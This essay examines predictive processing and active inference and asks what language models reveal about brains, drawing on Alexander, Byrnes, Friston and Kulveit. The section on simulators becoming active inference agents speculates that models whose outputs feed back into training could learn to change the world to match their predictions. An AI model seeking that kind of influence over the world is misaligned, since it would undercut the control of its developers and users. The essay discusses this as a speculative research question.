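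The philosopher Andy Clark called brains "essentially prediction machines" in 2013. Jakob Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*, from the same year, applies the reduction of prediction error to perception, action and everything mental in between. The broadest claim is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. It holds that anything that keeps itself in existence, down to a single cell, behaves as if it were reducing free energy, which in simple cases amounts to prediction error. *A tale of two densities* argues that researchers often confuse active inference, the theory of perception and action that follows from this principle, with theories about the brain alone. Evidence that brain cells signal errors, for example, supports theories about how the brain processes information but not necessarily Friston's account of action.

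### Three ways to reduce an error

Suppose a person's eyes are closed and the brain is estimating the angle of the elbow. It expects 50 degrees, but signals from the muscles and joints indicate 60. In a simple version of predictive coding, the brain looks for the estimate x that makes

½ [3(60 − x)² + (x − 50)²]

as small as possible. The first term measures the sensory error, and the second measures how far the estimate departs from what the brain expected. The 3 means that the brain treats the senses as three times as reliable as its expectation. Researchers call such a weight a precision.

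If the estimate starts at 50, the sensory error is 10, so the upward pull is 3 × 10 = 30. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises by 3, to 53. The upward pull is now 3 × 7 = 21 and the downward pull from the expectation is 3, so the next step adds 0.1 × (21 − 3) = 1.8. The estimate settles at 57.5, where the two pulls balance at 7.5.

On this theory, that process is perception. It takes a fraction of a second and needn't change any connections between brain cells. Learning is slower. The expectation itself moves a little towards 57.5, perhaps to 50.1, so that the next error will be smaller. The brain could also remove the error by moving the elbow to 50 degrees, which would make the expectation true. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* describes the same choice more generally, as one between changing beliefs and acting to make sensations match the prediction.

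Pretraining corresponds to the slow kind of change. In-context learning resembles the fast kind, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But a transformer doesn't pass on prediction errors in place of its input. It takes in the same numbers for "floor" whether it had given the word a probability of 0.3 or 0.0001. *Narrative as active inference* explains that predictive coding saves the brain work, because sensations it predicted accurately need no further processing. A standard language model still runs a full forward pass on even the most predictable word. So prediction errors shaped the model during training, but it doesn't use predictive coding when it reads.

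Predictive processing also has no equivalent of freezing a model's weights. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) notes that writers on predictive processing usually don't distinguish between training and running, and assume that brains learn all the time, at several speeds.

### What does "next-token predictor" describe?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the learning claim in February 2026 to defend language models against the charge that they are "just" next-token predictors. He argued that the charge confuses the process that built a system with what the system does. On his account, people and models match level by level:

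| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution | AI companies |
| How it learns | By predicting the next sensation | By predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world | A model of the world |
| How the parts carry this out | For example, activity on a doughnut-shaped surface in cells that track location | For example, positions on a curve that track the length of a line |

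Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander suggests, in an account he concedes is oversimplified, that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Yet an adult adding two numbers carries the one without any sense of predicting. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the model, but its internal steps need not look like guesses about the next token.

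The levels argument works against people who infer from the training objective that a model can't think. But if learning by prediction doesn't determine what a system does afterwards, then showing that brains learn by prediction wouldn't show that they predict from moment to moment, a consequence Alexander doesn't draw. The argument therefore relies on the learning claim and doesn't support the processing claim.

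A reader commenting on the essay noted that reward training alone could in principle produce exactly the same weights as pretraining, though nobody could do this in practice. The two identical networks would write the same text, but only one would have learned by predicting, so calling a model a "next-token predictor" in the training sense describes its history.

The second row of the table also leaves out a difference. Several readers pointed out that people keep learning throughout life, whereas a model's weights normally stop changing after training. Alexander compares the two learning processes but doesn't discuss what happens when one of them stops.

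### The objection step by step

One commenter wrote that a language model can only "passively predict into the void". Another accepted that prediction is a tool the brain sometimes uses, but denied that it is the brain's organising principle. Combined with the point about frozen weights, these complaints suggest a more direct objection to predictive theories:

1. To predict is to form an expectation, compare it with what happens and correct the error.
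2. A language model does this in pretraining but not when it writes.
3. A language model answers questions and solves problems when it writes.
4. So a system can answer questions and solve problems without predicting.
5. If a system can do these things without predicting, prediction is not the basis of cognition.
6. So prediction is not the basis of cognition.

The first premise uses a demanding definition of prediction. If forming an estimate counts as prediction, a base model also predicts when it writes, and the second premise is false. But predictive processing needs errors as well as estimates, so the demanding definition is fair here. The fifth premise is the weak one, because "basis" could refer to any of the three claims, and because how one system does something doesn't determine how another does it. For example, a calculator multiplies without having learned times tables, but we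 can't infer from this how children multiply.

The objection doesn't weaken the learning claim, because the model acquired its abilities from prediction errors. An ability can remain usable after the process that produced it has stopped. After a brain infection in 1985, the British musician Clive Wearing could hardly form new memories of events, but he could still play the piano.

Rewards are a more serious problem for the learning claim. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies rewards for things such as food, warmth and play, and so determines what the rest of the brain learns to do.

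Researchers describe reward learning in terms of prediction errors, but these are errors about how good an outcome is. Suppose a child thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a cup contains juice, and it does. The child learns from the error of 0.7 to expect juice from that cup. If the child had given vinegar the same probability and the cup had contained vinegar, the error would again have been 0.7, but the child would have learned to avoid the cup. The sensory error is the same in both cases, so something else must determine which outcome the child seeks.

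In young songbirds, the two kinds of learning combine closely. The birds memorise an older bird's song, then practise thousands of times, and dopamine cells in their brains respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the memorised version. When a bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. In Byrnes's theory, other circuits learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, such as goosebumps or crying, which lets innate rewards respond to learned ideas. According to the Asterisk essay, the details of the theory are far from confirmed. But if it is even roughly right, prediction error is only part of how brains learn. Similarly, developers usually add reward training to a model that has learned by prediction.

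The objection has a little force against the processing claim. A frozen model uses no error signals while it produces fluent, relevant language, so anyone who thought no system could do this was wrong. But the processing claim is about what brains do, and the evidence for it comes mostly from reading times and brain recordings.

The theory also allows for generation without correction. One reply in the Astral Codex Ten discussion compared a model's output to a dream, which might start from the feeling of lying on a pillow and turn into a story about eating a giant marshmallow. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) makes a similar comparison, citing the view that perception is a "constrained hallucination", which error signals keep in line with reality. It also asks the reader to imagine learning about the world only by overhearing conversations that switch every few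 minutes to other speakers, in other years. A listener who heard that a woman drew her sword and shouted about heretics would have to consider whether this was medieval history, a fantasy story or a video game. A system that learned this way and then spoke without correction would probably mix fact and fiction, as language models do.

So the writing model's best-known failing is roughly what the theory predicts. This is weak support, because nearly any theory would predict some factual errors from a system that can't check its facts.

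### Hearing a word and saying it

Writing is an action, so the unifying claim must explain what error writing reduces. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay about the risks of future AI, Byrnes argues that language models are a poor guide here because they turn observations into behaviour in a way that brains don't. Pretraining a model on text where the next letter is "a" makes it more likely to write "a" in that context. A person watching someone else learns to predict sights and sounds, but acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no simple way to translate those predictions into commands.

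In a discussion of the essay series, Byrnes described Alice hearing Bob say something in a certain situation. A language model trained on Bob's words would start saying the same thing in that situation. Alice might instead ask Bob what he is talking about. She may learn that Bob would say it again, but Byrnes considers that learning to predict rather than learning to imitate. He suspects that a reflex to repeat whatever Bob said would make learning harder for her.

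According to Byrnes, people imitate one another because they want to, and such wants ultimately come from rewards. Someone may take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, or avoid it if a person they despise does. If you see a man queue and get ice cream, you learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but you join the queue only if you want some.

A critic replied that models do more than repeat, since training on varied computer code makes them better at quite different tasks. The critic added that people also absorb skills from others without consciously picturing what a particular person would say, and that people do learn by imitation, whatever one calls it.

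A base model can also distinguish Alice from Bob. If it has read a transcript of their conversation, it can give Bob's remark a high probability after Bob's name, and "What are you talking about?" a high probability after Alice's. But Alice can expect Bob to say something without saying it herself, whereas the model has no separate channel for its own speech. It uses the same probability to predict Bob's line when it reads and to produce that line when it writes.

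Byrnes estimates that 99 per cent of the explanation for a current model's skilful output is that people would write something similar. He illustrates this with an imagined difficult proof, which a network with random weights might find with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human feedback and 30 per cent after training with verifiable rewards. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increases, or 95 per cent, slightly less than his estimate. Counting factors of ten also understates how much the last step matters to a user, for whom a 30 per cent chance of a proof is much more useful than a 1 per cent chance. Byrnes accepts that his estimate may stop holding as reward training grows.

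His argument is compatible with the learning claim, since he accepts that brains learn to predict what they will see and hear. But it conflicts with the unifying claim, because in his view Alice uses predictions in deciding what to say, while rewards explain why she says it.

### Action as a prediction that the body fulfils

In active inference, the brain produces movement by predicting what the muscles and joints will feel like, rather than by sending commands to the muscles, as in the traditional account. Reflexes in the spinal cord then move the body until the prediction is right.

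In the elbow example, the brain expects an angle of 50 degrees, but the actual angle is 60. If reflexes remove a fifth of the difference at each step, the angle goes from 60 to 58, then 56.4, then 55.1, and approaches 50. The movement makes true an expectation that was wrong when the brain formed it.

This can't work with the precisions used earlier, because the brain's estimate would quickly rise to 57.5. The brain would then predict nearly the angle the arm already had, so the arm would hardly move. To act, the brain must temporarily give less weight to evidence that the arm hasn't moved. If the expectation counts 19 times as much as the senses, the estimate settles at (60 + 19 × 50) / 20 = 50.5, and the arm moves toward that angle.

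The same idea can explain why Alice doesn't repeat what Bob says. Her prediction of his voice is about what she will hear, and she has no reflex that could make Bob speak. Only a prediction about her own lips and tongue would make her talk. Active inference is thus consistent with Byrnes's claim that expecting a sound differs from producing it. The two accounts differ on motivation, which active inference explains by Alice's expectations about herself.

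Choices work in a similar way. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues, on which an agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and asks which actions would most probably have led there. Suppose a woman expects to stay dry. With an umbrella she stays dry 90 per cent of the time, and without one 30 per cent. If both choices are equally likely at first, then given that she stayed dry, the probability that she took the umbrella is

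(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of reward training with a penalty has the same form, so an assistant trained this way is closer to an active inference agent than a base model is.

A writing model might also be said to make its predictions come true, because the software picks a word from the model's distribution and adds it to the text, though nothing can prevent the word from appearing. When the software picks "floor", "floor" always appears. An arm movement can be blocked. If someone holds the arm still, the elbow stays at 60 degrees, the error remains, and the brain has to push harder or give up the expectation. An agent that runs a command is more like the brain moving the arm, because the command may fail and produce an error message.

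### Could a simulator become an active inference agent?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models differ from active inference agents only in degree. Kulveit and rosehadshar translate janus's account of simulators into predictive processing terms. A simulator becomes a generative model, which is a model of what causes the sensory input. The next token in the training data becomes a sensation, and the training loss becomes prediction error. In a comment on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, janus accepted the translation and said they hadn't known about predictive processing or active inference when they wrote about simulators.

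The translation leaves out action, since a pure simulator doesn't affect the world it models. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models do affect the world of text they model. Web pages include text that models have written, people carry out plans that models suggest, and other software runs on model output. A model's words count as actions in this sense, but the model mostly doesn't perceive their effects. In 2023, developers trained a new generation about once a year, and what the previous model had done in use had little influence on the training data.

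Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this loop could close, from slowest to fastest. A model's published text could end up in the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from users' replies. They predict that models would then become more aware of themselves and learn to change the world to match their predictions. They note that a model currently takes in its own words the same way as anyone else's, and compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

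*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training strengthens the same computation in the new model. This could happen, but it doesn't require the model to seek influence. The text is fixed during any one round of pretraining, so the loss rewards the new model for predicting the explanation regardless of how it became popular. The essay cautions that the process involves no "wanting" and labels its predictions about closing the loop as speculative.

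In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark and Friston, see a deeper difference. They argue that an organism must act to stay alive, so its model must capture and control what it will sense as a result of its own actions. Acting also tests the model, as when an infant bangs a toy that seemed to pass through a wall. They consider this essential to genuine understanding, and call the models that generative AI systems learn "passive".

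Ortega and colleagues' example of the two doors supports part of this, because it shows that a passive learner can draw wrong conclusions about its own actions, but it doesn't show that the learner understands nothing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference may mostly disappear as feedback gets faster. Agents that see the results of their commands have already narrowed it, though most of them still don't update their weights based on those results.

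Some philosophers doubt that closing the loop would be enough. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that reducing expected free energy could give an artificial agent a standard of its own, so that things would matter to it. It also considers the objection that such an agent might only be a model of an autonomous being, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. To be autonomous, the agent might need a material body.

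### Does the theory rule anything out?

If people act to reduce prediction error, it is hard to see why they don't sit in a dark room. One commenter on Alexander's essay noted that a life of darkness and bland oatmeal would be very easy to predict, but most people would find it torture. The usual answer is that people expect to eat, move about and see others, so a dark room would surprise them. If someone expects a 0.99 probability of company each day, a day alone has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, compared with 0.01 for a day with company.

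Active inference also gives agents a reason to explore. In the version that *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* applies to brain data, an agent values a plan both for leading to outcomes the agent prefers and for reducing its uncertainty. For example, opening a box that is equally likely to contain either of two toys removes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty, while staring at a blank wall removes none.

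Critics object that this answer simply renames desires as expectations. A commenter made this complaint about Friston's use of "prediction", and argued that the ordinary distinction between predictions, goals and actions is useful. The mathematics supports the complaint. Let r(o) be the reward that a person gets from an outcome o, and define the probability with which they "expect" it as

p(o) = e^(r(o)) / Z,

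where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of the outcome is then −ln p(o) = ln Z − r(o), so the outcome with the highest reward always has the lowest surprisal. If cake has a reward of 2 and soup a reward of 0, the person "expects" cake with a probability of 0.88, and its surprisal is 0.13 against 2.13 for soup. If the person chooses soup, a theorist can swap the rewards, and soup becomes the expected outcome. Without independent evidence of what people expect, the theory fits either choice.

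Another commenter saw this as a strength. Computer scientists often show that two problems that look different are the same, and if acting could be reduced to predicting, a good predictor might be able to do more than people assume. That is a good reason to be interested in the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that brains work this way.

Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free-energy principle itself, and compares it to general principles in physics. Researchers can, however, test specific models of how a brain implements it. *The two conceptions of active inference* makes a related distinction between active inference as a theory of agency and as a design for an intelligent system, and attributes much of the confusion about active inference to writers who don't say which they mean.

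Specific models do rule out some results. Predictive coding implies that the brain responds less to what it expects, and Copeland and Payne found that it fits some evidence on reading better than other evidence. The active inference account of movement implies that people give less weight to their sensations when they move. A touch does feel weaker when people produce it themselves, but the traditional account can also explain this with the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to the senses.

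On one such hypothesis, a person's conscious perception can't change without active inference. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* says it would count against this hypothesis if someone became aware of a stimulus while no active inference was taking place. But the paper defines active inference so broadly that removing all of it might make a person unconscious. It therefore also proposes a prediction that is easier to test, that changes in what a person perceives should be slower or less likely when there is less active inference or when it is less confident.

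The charge is therefore fair against the most general form of the unifying claim, but not against every model based on it. A theorist could describe a language model that is generating text as reducing some error or other, so the numbered objection cannot refute the general claim, and nothing a language model does could support it.

### What can language models show about brains?

An observation supports or weakens a theory only if its likelihood depends on whether the theory is true. The fixed weights of chatbots don't meet this condition. Companies freeze a model because they want to release the version they tested and, as one commenter noted, because they don't want users' prompts to alter it, and they would have these reasons whether or not brains run on prediction. The lack of a correct next token during generation is also uninformative, since people writing something new have no finished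 copy to check it against either.

However, language models can be counterexamples to claims that something is impossible, such as the claim that no learner could learn grammar from prediction errors, or that fluent language requires constant correction.

If a network learned language equally well from the same text through a task that involved no prediction, the success of next-token training would be weaker evidence that brains learn by predicting, because prediction would not be the only method that works. Antonello and Huth's comparison with a translation program gives some support to this possibility, but it measured how well features match brain scans, not how well a network learns.

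A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a harder test, which is to train a model on material without any grammatical language and see whether it invents one. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, although they had not grown up with one. The commenter was sure that the model would never do the same, and took this to show that brains do something besides predicting. Someone suggested in reply that the children could draw on everything they had seen and done. The commenter said that nobody seemed to have tried the experiment. A fair test would need a group of models that communicate with one another and share a world to communicate about, since the Nicaraguan children created their language together.

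Researchers could more easily test what continued learning adds. They could take two copies of one model, freeze one and update the other after every sentence. They could then remove the earlier sentences from both copies' prompts and see which copy still preferred the sentence forms it had read, as people do ten sentences later. If only the updated copy did, error-driven learning would be a more plausible explanation of the human effect. To find out whether people's preferences come from prediction errors, researchers would still have to test people, for example by varying how surprising the sentences are.
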